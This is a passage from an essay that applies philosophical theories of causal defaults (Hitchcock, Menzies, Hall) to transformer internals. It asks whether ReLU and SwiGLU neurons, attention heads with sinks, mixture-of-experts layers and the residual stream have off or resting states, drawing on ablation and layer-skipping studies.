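How much an activation adds to the next unit's sum depends on how the total is split between the activation and the bias, so the fact that a zero adds nothing does not by itself make it more than a label. In the original version, an activation of zero adds nothing and the next unit's bias is 1. In the other version, the same state is stored as 3, which adds 6, but the bias is −5, so the total is the same. In general, if the next unit computes Wh + b and we store h′ = h + k instead of h, it has to compute Wh′ + (b − Wk) to keep the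 function unchanged. Someone who thinks that the default depends on how the network physically stores its numbers could still distinguish the two versions. That would be hard to combine with the idea that a default depends on how the component behaves, because the two versions behave in the same way.

The same change affects the isolation and inheritance tests. If we cut the connection into the next unit, that unit is left with only its bias, which is 1 in the original version and −5 in the other. Suppose the next unit also applies ReLU, and zero is the default for both its stored input and its output. It then fails the inheritance test when its bias is 1 and passes when its bias is −5. Treating the bias as background avoids this difference, provided that we translate the default of the stored activation. The default input, h = 0 in the original version and h′ = 3 in the other, then gives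 the next unit a default of 1 in both.

The mean is not a resting state, even though mean ablation gives the same result in both versions. The unit's activation is not 1 on any of these inputs, and nothing makes it return to 1 when it is left alone. The mean also depends on which inputs we include. Adding another input on which h is 4 would raise the mean from 1 to 1.6 without changing the unit.

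The mean also depends on how we label the states. Suppose the network stores h², and the next unit takes the square root before multiplying by 2 and adding 1. The stored values are now 0, 0, 0 and 16, with a mean of 4. That corresponds to h = 2, so the next unit gets 5 instead of 3. A particular state remains the same under any relabelling that keeps the states distinct, as long as we translate its label. But this is as true of the state where h = 4 as of the state where h = 0, so being unaffected by relabelling is not enough to make a value the default.

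### A normal course for the whole network

Menzies's approach might give us a way to choose the state. If we treat as normal any of the three inputs that give h = 0, the network's equations make the unit's normal value h = 0 in one version and h′ = 3 in the other. The next unit receives 1 in both versions. The mean value of 1 cannot be the unit's normal value under this approach because none of the four inputs produces it.

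But a value that is normal for each unit separately may not be normal for all of them together. Suppose a layer has four units and the network receives four equally common inputs. Each unit responds to a different input with an activation of 4 and stays at 0 on the other three:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Input C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
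| Input D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Zero is the usual value for every unit, but no input sets all four to zero. Every unit has a mean of 1, but no input sets all four to 1 either. On Menzies's account, we would have to choose one of the four inputs as the normal starting point, and one unit would then have a normal value of 4. If we chose a different input, that unit's normal value would be 0.

This needn't be a problem for Menzies, who already accepts that causal claims depend on context. But the farmer and the food agency each had a reason for their view of what was normal. If a network receives these four inputs equally often, frequency gives no reason to treat one as more normal than the others. To explain why the network responded to A as it did, someone could compare A with B, C or D, and each comparison would involve a different pair of units.

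## Do single neurons and attention heads have an off state?

An off state would be a value at which a component contributes nothing and to which it returns when nothing drives it. Whether an MLP neuron has one depends mainly on its activation function, the fixed nonlinear function that turns its weighted input into its activation. An attention head's output is a weighted average with no such function applied to it, and in most models the weights must sum to one.

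### Neurons with an exact zero

ReLU turns every negative input into zero. Two smoother functions, GELU and SiLU, are now more common in language models. GELU multiplies the input z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. SiLU multiplies z by σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which rises from 0 to 1 as z increases.

| Weighted input z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −0.000001 | −0.033 |
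| −2.5 | 0 | −0.016 | −0.190 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.154 | −0.189 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |

ReLU's zero is more than a label because a whole range of inputs leads to the off state, whatever number the network uses to store it. As long as the weighted input stays negative, changing it makes no difference downstream. Similarly, a dormant neuron in a neuron diagram is in the same state whether it gets no stimulus or a strong inhibiting one.

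A flat stretch doesn't identify a default by itself, though. A function that outputs 0 for inputs below 0, outputs 1 for inputs above 1, and rises in between is flat at both ends, so we would need some other reason to call 0 the off state rather than 1. ReLU avoids this problem because it is flat only for inputs below 0.

ReLU neurons also output zero most of the time. *Stochastic activations* (Lomeli, Douze and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters twice, once with ReLU and once with SiLU. With ReLU, 94.8% of the activations were exactly zero, compared with 0.0002% with SiLU.

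Some of those ReLU zeros are misleading because they come from dead neurons. Lomeli and colleagues found that the input weights of many neurons had shrunk to less than a thousandth of the average size, which made those neurons useless on any input. The survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) describes this as a known weakness of ReLU. A dead neuron isn't switched off in the usual sense, because it has no other state.

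Other models have similar shares of zeros. *BitSparse* (2026) reports measurements for two models that use squared ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and z² for positive ones. In Nemotron-H-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, 92.7% of the activations were zero on average, and the lowest average for any of 256 batches of text was 91.8%. In a model with 162 million parameters, the share was about 50% at the start of training and rose quickly to 82%. We would expect random weights to give a share of about 50%, because they make a negative weighted input about as likely as a positive one. So the activation function makes an off state possible, but the neurons are off most of the time only after training.

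### Neurons that only come close to zero

With GELU or SiLU, a neuron's activation is exactly zero only when its weighted input is exactly zero. It also approaches zero when the input is very negative, but not steadily. In the SiLU column, lowering the input from −0.5 to −1 makes the activation more negative, and lowering it further to −2.5 brings the activation back to about −0.19, its value at −0.5. An activation of −0.19 could therefore come from a neuron that is close to switching on or far from it.

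Most current models add a further complication. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely used design is SwiGLU, which appears in Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral. It calculates two numbers for each neuron from the layer's input x and multiplies them:

- u = x · w_up
- g = SiLU(x · w_gate)
- a = u × g

The neuron contributes the product a, so g acts as a gate on u. But the gate doesn't fully close. If the input to the gate is −5, g is −0.033. When u is 4, a is about −0.13, which may be negligible. When u is 40, a is about −1.3. With ReLU in the gate, the same input would make a exactly zero for any value of u.

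A SwiGLU neuron does pass two of the tests from the previous section. These equations have no bias, so if x is zero, u, g and a are all zero. If we take the zero vector as the default for x, the neuron produces zero in isolation and inherits this default from its input. However, because of layer normalisation, x is never the zero vector when the model runs normally, so a zero input is close to the empty environment that Hall rejected.

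Some researchers argue that these models still have an off state for practical purposes, because many activations are small enough to ignore. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) tested how many they could set to zero. Their rule keeps the largest entries of a vector, by absolute value, until these make up a fraction p of the sum of all the absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if the entries are 6, 3, −0.5 and 0.5, the sum is 10, so with p = 0.9 the rule keeps only 6 and 3. They lowered p until accuracy on a set of standard benchmarks fell by 1%, then recorded the share of entries removed.

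| Model | Product a | Gate g | Layer input x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 50.2% | 22.8% | 28.5% |
| Gemma3-27B | 74.1% | 53.0% | 50.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.9% | 28.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 46.5% | 17.2% | 42.0% |

Szatkowski and colleagues call this functional sparsity, and they found that it tends to increase with model size. I doubt that it is evidence of an off state. The layer input x hasn't passed through an activation function, so nobody would expect its entries to behave like switches. Yet in three of these four models, the researchers could remove a larger share of x than of the gate. The experiment seems to show that small entries in a long vector matter little, whatever produced them. The share also varied between benchmarks, and it would change if the researchers allowed a loss of 2% instead of 1%, whereas whether a ReLU neuron is at zero doesn't depend on the loss they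 allow.

### Zero against the mean in an image network

People sometimes think of zero as the natural replacement value because of an older experiment. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) studied how much image classifiers rely on individual units. Their networks had learned to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten categories. The networks were convolutional, which means they slide small filters across an image. The outputs of one filter at all positions form a *feature map*.

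The researchers ablated more and more feature maps and measured how quickly accuracy fell. It fell significantly more slowly when they set the maps to zero than when they set them to their mean, even though they calculated a separate mean for every element of a map. They therefore used zero in their other experiments.

The networks' use of ReLU may explain this. Setting many units that are usually zero to their means makes them all weakly active at once, which might not happen on any image, as in the earlier example with four units. Morcos and colleagues noted that fixing a unit at a very unlikely value would probably harm performance drastically.

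The result is consistent with zero being the off state of a ReLU unit, but also with the weaker claim that later layers often receive zero. For ReLU units, zero is both the proposed off state and a very common value, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations. We also can't conclude much from it about components without ReLU.

### Where an attention head's zero comes from

An attention head gets its weights by comparing a *query* vector from the current token with a *key* vector from each token it can draw on. A function called *softmax* turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head uses them to average the tokens' *value* vectors:

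output = Σ A_j × v_j, where Σ A_j = 1

In some models, including GPT-2, each value vector contains a learned bias b, so that v_j = W x_j + b. Because the weights sum to one, the bias contributes the same amount however the head distributes them:

Σ A_j × (W x_j + b) = (Σ A_j × W x_j) + b

Suppose a head gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two tokens whose values without the bias are 2 and −1. The output is 1.1. With a bias of 5, the values become 7 and 4, and the output becomes 6.1. If the weights were 0.2 and 0.8 instead, the output would be −0.4 without the bias and 4.6 with it, which is again a difference of 5.

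We can therefore remove the bias from the head and add its contribution to the layer's own output bias without changing what the model computes. TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, can do this for every head in a layer. Its documentation, *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, gives the formula:

new output bias = old output bias + the sum over heads of (b × the head's output matrix)

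A note on the library's methods, *further comments*, concludes that the value bias of a head "has nothing to do with the head". Still, moving the bias from the head to the layer changes the result of zero ablation. In the example, setting the head's output to zero removes 6.1 when the bias is in the head, but only 1.1 when it is in the layer. The two models are otherwise equivalent, so for heads with value biases, what counts as zero output depends on where the bias is stored. This is a practical case of the relabelling problem in the previous section, and mean ablation again has the same effect in both versions.

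Many newer models have no value biases, so their stored weights give only one version of each head's output. But an equivalent model with value biases would be easy to write down. Anyone who treats zero as special in a bias-free model would therefore have to argue that the choice between equivalent sets of weights matters.

The argument depends on the tokens' weights summing to one, which they don't in OpenAI's gpt-oss models. These models include an extra learned term in the softmax that takes some of the weight but has no value vector. Suppose this term takes 0.9 in the example, leaving 0.07 and 0.03 for the two tokens. The output is now 0.11 without the bias and 0.61 with it. The bias contributes 0.5 instead of 5, and this contribution varies with the extra term's share, so a constant in the layer can no longer replace it. As that share approaches one, everything the head adds shrinks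 to zero, including the bias, so zero is not just a convention for such a head.

### Heads that write almost nothing

In most models, an attention head's weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant. Many heads then put most of the weight on a single token, usually the first in the text, which researchers call an *attention sink*. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains that this token's value vector is close to zero, so the weight on it adds very little to the head's output.

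*One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, shows that the length of a head's output can't exceed the weighted average of the lengths of the value vectors. If the sink has a weight of 0.95 and a value vector of length 0.1, and all the other value vectors have a length of at most 4, the output's length is at most 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.295.

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) call a head *active* on a token if it contributes significantly to the residual stream there, and *dormant* if it contributes minimally. They studied how these two states arise in a transformer with one layer and one head, which learned to predict sequences of characters. Each character usually depended only on the one before it, but the character after any of three trigger characters was a copy of the one before the trigger.

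The MLP learned the ordinary transitions, and the head learned to copy. On trigger characters, the head put its attention weight on the preceding character. On all other characters, it put its weight on the token that marks the start of the sequence, which had the smallest value vector. Guo and colleagues also found that the heavy weight on the start token and its small value vector reinforce each other during training. More weight on the token pushes its value vector towards zero, and a smaller value vector makes the token a better place for surplus weight.

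They found similar behaviour in Llama 2-7B, where one head in layer 16 is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on text from Wikipedia. Setting its output to zero barely changes the model's predictions on Wikipedia text.

Sinks appear to form because a head's attention weights must sum to one. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a softmax model must form a sink on a task where a head should act only after a trigger. A model that computes its attention weights with ReLU can solve the same task without a sink, because its weights can all be zero. In experiments, Guo and colleagues found that replacing softmax with ReLU removed the sink in their small model.

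### Telling a silent head from a sink

Attention weights alone may not be enough to identify an inactive head. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 ways of finding inactive heads in 14 models. For each input, the study set the outputs of the selected heads to zero and checked whether accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within 1% of the original.

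The researchers could safely remove 4.6% of heads on average when they selected heads by the weight each gave to the first token, and 12.2% when they used the best of the other measures for each model. The gap was largest in the OLMo-2 models. In the instruction-tuned version, they could safely remove 1.5% of heads with the first-token measure and 19.5% with the best measure. The most reliable measure overall was the length of a head's output relative to the outputs of other heads in the same layer.

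*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that heads with strong first-token sinks consistently have little effect on MMLU when ablated, in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. This can be reconciled with the findings of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. They removed many heads together, which leaves fewer others to compensate, while the *Garbage Attention* experiment removed one at a time. A strong sink can also be a good sign that a head is inactive even if many inactive heads have no strong sink. A head without one can still have a small output because several of the tokens it attends to have small values, or because large values cancel out.

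A sink can also have a value vector that is far from zero. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sink in vision transformers, which treat small patches of an image as tokens. The attention weights look alike in both, but a head with a *no-operation* sink adds almost nothing, while a head with a *broadcast* sink adds nearly the same vector at every position.

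Fesser and colleagues prove that a no-operation sink must have a small value. Suppose that the sink always gets a weight of at least 1 − ε, that the head's output never has a length greater than δ, and that no value vector is longer than V. The length of the sink's value vector is then at most:

(δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and V = 5, the limit is about 0.37. The limit approaches zero as ε and δ approach zero.

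They then intervened on both kinds of sink in trained models and measured the effect on the final layer:

| Intervention | No-operation sink | Broadcast sink |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | Little change | Large change |
| Use the sink's value from another image | Little change | Fairly small change |
| Use an ordinary token's value | Large change | Large change |
| Remove the attention to the sink | Large change | Large change |

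The no-operation column is good evidence that these heads have something like an off state. Replacing the sink's value with zero is harmless, but replacing it with an ordinary value is not, so the later layers seem to depend on the head's output staying near zero.

The broadcast column is harder to describe as on or off. The sink's value from another image works almost as well as the original, so the head's contribution must be largely the same for every image, like a bias stored in an attention head. If such a head has a default, it is probably that contribution, and setting the head to zero would move it away from its default.

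### Is a dormant head at rest?

Some interpretability researchers already describe dormant heads as resting. A comment in the source code of TransformerLens, reproduced in *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, says that heads "tend to use position 0 as a resting state". The library therefore adds a start token to the text by default, even for models trained without one.

The isolation test gives a different answer. If we cut a head off from the current token by setting its query vector to zero, all the scores are zero and softmax gives every token the same weight. With ten tokens, each gets a weight of 0.1. The head then outputs the plain average of their values, which needn't be small. To stay dormant, the head needs a query that matches the sink's key much better than any other key, just as Hall's helicopter needs power to keep hovering.

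A better way to defend the idea is to follow Hitchcock, who treats digestion as a default because it continues unless something interferes with it. A head in Guo and colleagues' small model likewise stays dormant from one character to the next until a trigger appears. On this view, the trigger is the deviation and the sink token is one of the background conditions. This also fits Fesser and colleagues' finding that removing attention to a no-operation sink is disruptive, since doing so takes away one of those conditions.

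On this view, a head learns its resting state during training, and that state is relative to a kind of input. The head in Llama 2-7B is dormant on encyclopedia articles and active on code. If we take prose as the normal input, as Menzies's approach would allow, dormancy is normal and activity needs an explanation. A user who only writes code would naturally say the opposite. We can avoid this relativity by treating the dormant state as special because the head then adds almost nothing, but in a model with value biases, whether that is true depends on whether we count the bias as part of the head's output.

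An experiment by Fesser and colleagues supports the idea that sinks stand in for a missing off state. They trained a vision transformer with gates that could scale down the attention output directly. The number of no-operation sinks they detected fell from 0.25 per image to zero, as we would expect if the gates had replaced them. But the number of broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image, so the gates also changed how the model shared information between positions.

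### The most common value as a default

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) come closest to asking the philosophical question of whether activations have default values. They suggest that each neuron has a "default-mode" activation, typically zero, which it takes when the input contains none of the features it responds to. The neuron moves away from this value in proportion to the features present.

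Their "neurons" are the individual numbers in an attention head's output, before the head's output matrix is applied. They chose these because no activation function favours positive values there. Most of the neurons they plotted had values clustered symmetrically around zero. One exception was a neuron in RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, whose values had two peaks, neither at zero.

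If a neuron has a default value, ablating the neuron by fixing its activation at that value should do less damage than fixing it at any other constant. Any constant removes the information that the activation carried, but one far from the default should do further damage by giving the later layers an unfamiliar input.

To estimate it, Pochinkov and colleagues divided each neuron's range into narrow bins, counted how often its activation fell into each one, and took the midpoint of the fullest bin. They call replacing the activation with this value *peak ablation*. They then ablated randomly chosen neurons in steps of 10% and measured how often the model's top prediction was correct:

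| Model and share of neurons ablated | Original accuracy | Peak | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 50% | 60.1% | 51.3% | 49.7% | 48.0% |
| Mistral 7B, 90% | 60.1% | 11.7% | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| OPT 1.3B, 90% | 55.1% | 12.8% | 12.6% | 11.1% |
| ViT (images), 50% | 80.3% | 47.7% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| RoBERTa, 50% | 73.0% | 52.6% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| RoBERTa, 90% | 73.0% | 6.4% | 10.5% | 11.2% |

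Peak ablation did best in Mistral and OPT, the two models that predict the next word. The differences between the three constants are small compared with the damage they all do, and in the image model the differences are not statistically significant. In RoBERTa, peak ablation was best with half the neurons ablated and worst with 90% ablated, and zero was best at that level. I think that reversal is weak evidence, because the model was hardly working with 90% ablated.

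Replacing activations with ones from runs on random input usually did much more damage. With half of Mistral's neurons ablated this way, accuracy was between 17.9% and 27.0%, depending on the kind of random input. This supports the idea that unfamiliar values are harmful, but it doesn't show that the most familiar value is a default.

A component's most common state may be one that something has to keep it in. A street lamp in a far northern town might be on for twenty hours a day in winter, but it is off when nothing supplies it with current. Similarly, a neuron that responds to English text would have a high activation on nearly every input from an English dataset. The peak of its activation distribution would be the value it takes when its feature is present, which is the reverse of what Pochinkov and colleagues mean by a default mode. On Japanese text the peak would move, although the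 neuron would be the same.

Peak ablation sets the neuron with two peaks to whichever peak is higher, even if the difference is tiny. Gallow's lamp switch has no single default, and counting how often it is in each position wouldn't give it one. The neuron might likewise have two equally ordinary states and no off state.

Finally, the peak partly depends on how we measure the activation. Adding a constant to every activation shifts the peak by the same amount, as it does the mean, so peak ablation avoids the bookkeeping problem with value biases. But using wider bins or changing the scale can move the peak relative to the activations. For example, squaring a set of positive activations pushes values below 0.5 closer together and spreads larger ones apart, which can move the fullest bin towards zero.

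In Halpern and Hitchcock's terms, the peak is a statistical norm, so peak ablation could be a reasonable choice for someone who accepts their theory. Under Hitchcock's own definition, the default is the value we would expect without any intervening causes. A histogram doesn't show that value, because it records the neuron's activations while its causes were acting on it.

### Components that a model does switch off

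Designers can give a model an off state, usually to save computation. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes several methods. TurboSparse replaces the smooth function in a gated layer with ReLU, adds another ReLU to the other branch, and continues training. Q-Sparse keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

Using ReLU instead of SiLU needn't hurt performance much. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) compared 1.5-billion-parameter models and found that the two gave equivalent prediction loss, though SiLU was slightly more accurate on benchmark tasks. It also trained ReLU models with a penalty on the total size of their activations, which pushes more activations to exactly zero.

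Lomeli and colleagues introduced the off state near the end of training. Their method chose at random between SiLU and ReLU for each negative input during most of training, then used only ReLU for the last 5% of the steps. The best of these versions had exact zeros in 88.5% of its activations. Its prediction loss was 2.138, compared with 2.122 for the ordinary SiLU model and 2.161 for a model that used ReLU throughout. Two models can therefore perform a task about equally well even if only one has neurons with an exact off state. Whether a neuron has one seems to depend more on how the designers built and trained the model than on the task.

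A ReLU neuron is off because of its own input, whereas under Q-Sparse a neuron can be off because others are more active. Suppose four activations are 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the model keeps the two largest (K = 2). It keeps 5 and 4 and sets the others to zero. If we lower the first activation to 0 before the selection, the model keeps 4 and 3. The third neuron, which had been off, replaces the first, so it plays the part of Backup in Early Preemption.

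*Mixture-of-experts* models switch off much larger components. Each layer contains many MLPs, called experts, and a small component called a router chooses a few of them for each token. Szatkowski and colleagues studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token. The model doesn't run the other 120, so they contribute nothing. An expert that isn't run is off whatever units or bias we choose. Even within the chosen experts, Szatkowski and colleagues could set many activations to zero with little loss.

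An unselected expert produces no activation, which is different from producing an activation of zero, so McDonald's caution about the value 0 applies here. To represent the difference in a causal model, we need one variable for whether the expert runs and another for its output. "Not running" is a very plausible default for the first variable, because an expert runs only if the router selects it, just as a neuron in a neuron diagram fires only if something stimulates it.

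But the experts in a layer can't all be off, their default, at the same time, because the router always selects eight. There are also two natural ways to work out what would have happened if an expert had not run. If we delete the expert's output after the router has chosen, the layer adds the outputs of the remaining seven. If we lower the expert's score before the router chooses, the expert in ninth place runs instead. The model's prediction might depend on the expert in one case and not in the other.

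## Does the residual stream have a resting value?

The network uses a neuron's activation once, but the residual stream carries its value forward through every layer. This makes it the part of a transformer that most resembles an inertial variable, whose default is whatever value it had a moment before. If we combine a layer's attention and MLP steps, the update at one token position is:

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

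Here x(l) is the stream as it enters layer l, and f(x(l)) is the vector that the layer adds. The function f differs from layer to layer, and through attention it also depends on the streams at earlier positions. If the layer adds nothing, the stream stays as it was. We can therefore write its default in the form that Hitchcock uses for velocity in Newtonian physics:

Def(x(l+1)) = x(l)

Suppose the stream enters a layer as (2, 1) and leaves it as (3, 1). Its default on leaving was the value it entered with, (2, 1), so the layer's contribution of (1, 0) is a deviation from a default contribution of zero. On another prompt the stream might enter as (−4, 7), which would then be its default on leaving, so the stream has no fixed default even though the layer's default contribution is still zero.

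This reading works only for some designs. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) compares two places to put layer normalisation. In most current language models, a layer normalises only the copy of the stream that it reads, so a contribution of zero leaves the stream unchanged. The original transformer normalised the sum of the stream and the layer's contribution, giving x(l+1) = LN(x(l) + f(x(l))). In that design, a contribution of zero produces LN(x(l)), which need not equal x(l).

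### Back to the embedding

If the default for each state is the state before it, the chain of defaults ends at x(0), the token's embedding. The token alone determines the embedding, so no earlier state can serve as its default. Newton's laws similarly imply that an object's velocity persists by default, but they don't determine its initial velocity.

The inertial reading therefore gives a default for what each layer does, but not for the input. If we ask whether layer 9 caused the model to predict "Paris", we compare what happened with the case where layer 9 added nothing. But to ask whether the token "France" caused the prediction, we still have to choose another token to put in its place. Menzies would choose a normal input, but the update equation doesn't specify one.

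If every layer took its default, the embedding would reach the unembedding unchanged, and the model would score the next token from the current token alone. This state is well defined, but a language model never operates in it.

### A force that comes from the state itself

The comparison with velocity is imperfect because a layer computes its contribution from the stream it is about to change. If we count the layers as outside influences, every state of the stream is self-sustaining in Hitchcock's sense. If we count them as part of the system, the stream can change without outside influence, so a state is self-sustaining only if the layers add nothing in response to it.

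The inertial reading also conflicts with Hitchcock's Principle of Sufficient Reason, which says that a variable takes its default when all its parents do. If layer 1 adds nothing, x(2) takes its default. Layer 2 still reads the stream and adds something, so x(3) deviates from its default even though its parent, x(2), does not. Giving the contribution its own variable, with a default of zero, does not remove the conflict, because that variable is then nonzero when its parent, the stream, is at its default.

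As with a neuron's bias, we could treat the layer's trained weights either as the missing cause or as a background condition.

### The zero vector

The all-zero vector is another candidate for a resting value, and symmetry seems to favour it. We can rotate the stream without changing what the network computes, as long as we rotate everything that writes to it and undo the rotation wherever a layer reads from it. This holds exactly if normalisation only rescales vectors and we move its learned gains into the neighbouring weights. The zero vector is the only vector whose coordinates stay the same under every such rotation.

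But this shows only that zero keeps the same coordinates after a rotation, and a default value doesn't have to. Rotating the coordinate system might change a vector's coordinates from (3, 4) to (5, 0), but the vector would still represent the same state.

Layer normalisation gives a stronger reason to doubt that zero is a state of rest. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, so it discards the vector's scale:

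| Stream | What the next layer reads |
|---|---|
| (10, −10) | (1, −1) |
| (0.1, −0.1) | (1, −1) |
| (−0.1, 0.1) | (−1, 1) |

The last two streams are both close to zero, but the next layer receives them as opposites. At exactly zero the formula gives 0/0, which software avoids by adding a tiny constant to the denominator. A layer without biases would then receive zeros and, if the streams at all earlier positions were also zero, add nothing. The stream would stay at zero, but this state would be unstable, because a small push in any direction would soon become a full-sized signal.

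Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) have to exclude this point from a proof in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*. Their formula for the effect of a small change to the stream assumes that the network responds smoothly, which they say holds for normalisation away from zero norm.

Residual stream vectors also stay far from zero in practice. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that in seven models, their lengths fall in a narrow range. The vectors differ mainly in direction, which the zero vector lacks.

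### Why constant shifts are no longer harmless

For a single activation, we could add a constant to every stored value and correct the next unit's bias, leaving the function unchanged. Normalisation usually prevents this for the stream. To see why, take the simpler version in Chen and Wei, which divides a vector by its length, and ignore the learned gains:

| Stream | After normalisation | Stream shifted by (0, −8) | After normalisation |
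|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | (3, −4) | (0.6, −0.8) |
| (6, 8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (6, 0) | (1, 0) |

The next layer reads the same vector in both cases before the shift, but two different vectors after it. To restore the original vector, we would have to add (0, 1.6) in the first case and (−0.4, 0.8) in the second, and a fixed bias can't do both.

The one exception is full layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean, so adding the same number to every coordinate makes no difference. For example, (3, 1) and (1003, 1001) both become (1, −1). Some interpretability researchers use this to simplify a model's weights before studying it. In models with full layer normalisation, (5, 5) is also as good a candidate for "zero" as (0, 0), since both become (0, 0).

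This result supports the inertial reading. We can move a constant from an attention head to its layer's output bias without changing what the model computes, but we usually can't move a constant from one layer to the next, because everything that reads the stream in between would receive a different input. Whether a whole layer contributes zero therefore depends less on how we choose to write the parameters than whether a head outputs zero does.

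### Skipping layers

If a layer's default contribution is zero, we can put it in its default state by skipping it. Researchers have often skipped layers, usually to find out which ones they can remove to make a model faster.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes an early result from image networks. Networks that add each layer's output to a running total tolerate the deletion of single layers, but similar networks without the running total do not. The paper also reports the same test on transformers, where only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

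In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using a million tokens of text. The models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy, but intervening on the first layer was catastrophic. The damaged models spread their probability over many tokens instead of giving most of it to one wrong token. Lad and colleagues conclude that the first layer is an extension of the embedding. If so, the stream's starting value is its value after that layer, and skipping the layer removes part of the input.

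More recent models mostly follow the same pattern. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) ablated layers in Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and the first layer was always among the most important. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes an exception, LLaDA-8B, which generates text by diffusion. Its early layers are almost identical to one another, and researchers can prune them more heavily than usual.

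Su and colleagues did the most thorough test. They grouped the layers of four models in pairs and evaluated about 53,000 versions with different groups removed. They call a group critical if removing it alone more than doubles the model's perplexity, and the critical groups were usually the first ones. The table also shows what happened when they removed four groups, or eight layers, choosing the four that did the least damage:

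| Model | Critical groups | Original perplexity | Perplexity without eight layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 of 14 | 26.5 | 73.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5 of 17 | 32.0 | 46.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 of 16 | 13.7 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3 of 20 | 15.0 | 23.1 |

Skipping one middle layer may do little harm, but skipping several does considerable harm even with the best choice of layers. Su and colleagues also found that removing two nearby groups together usually does more harm than the sum of the harms from removing each alone.

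Models' tolerance for skipped layers doesn't show that zero is a layer's default, because models also tolerate many other changes to their middle layers. Lad and colleagues found that swapping neighbouring layers did even less harm than deleting one. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that running layers 18–22 of Qwen3-8B twice, without retraining, made the model more accurate on a set of exam questions.

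In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) overwrote single layers of GPT-2 Medium with the weights of a neighbouring layer. The model's predictions barely changed for 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs, with a KL divergence below 0.10 for each (zero means identical predictions). The remaining pair, the first two layers, had a KL divergence of 2.60.

A case where skipping layers does clearly less damage than some other change would be better evidence for zero. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) reports one. In Llama2-7B and BERT, skipping a few middle layers, so that they contributed nothing, was tolerable, but replacing the middle layers' weights with those of the central layer was significantly worse.

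### A stream that keeps growing

Skipping a layer might also do little harm because the layer changes the stream only slightly. The stream's vector tends to get longer as it passes through the network, so a contribution of a given size turns it less in later layers. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles turns a stream of length 10 by about 5.7 degrees, but a stream of length 100 by only about 0.57 degrees.

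*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) derives the growth from the update equation. Writing ‖x‖ for the length of x, and f for the contribution:

‖x + f‖² = ‖x‖² + 2(x · f) + ‖f‖²

If each layer's contribution is 0.3 times as long as the stream and at right angles to it, the stream's length grows by about 4.4% per layer, or fourfold over 32 layers. If each contribution instead points the same way as the stream, the length grows by 30% per layer, or more than 4,000-fold overall.

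Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how the residual stream grows in Llama 3.1 70B. The layers' contributions, relative to the stream, were fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. When they skipped a layer in the second half, later layers computed much the same contributions as before. But layers in the second half still mattered about as much as earlier ones for predicting the next token.

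The growth also complicates the idea that only a contribution of zero changes nothing. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that the next layer's computation depends far more on the stream's direction than on its length. If the stream is (10, 0) and a layer adds (10, 0), the next layer receives the same normalised vector as it would have without the addition. But the addition still has an effect, because a later contribution of (0, 5) now turns the stream by 14 degrees instead of 27. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) treats this loss of influence as a design flaw and proposes removing the part of each layer's output that only lengthens the stream.

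### A few enormous coordinates

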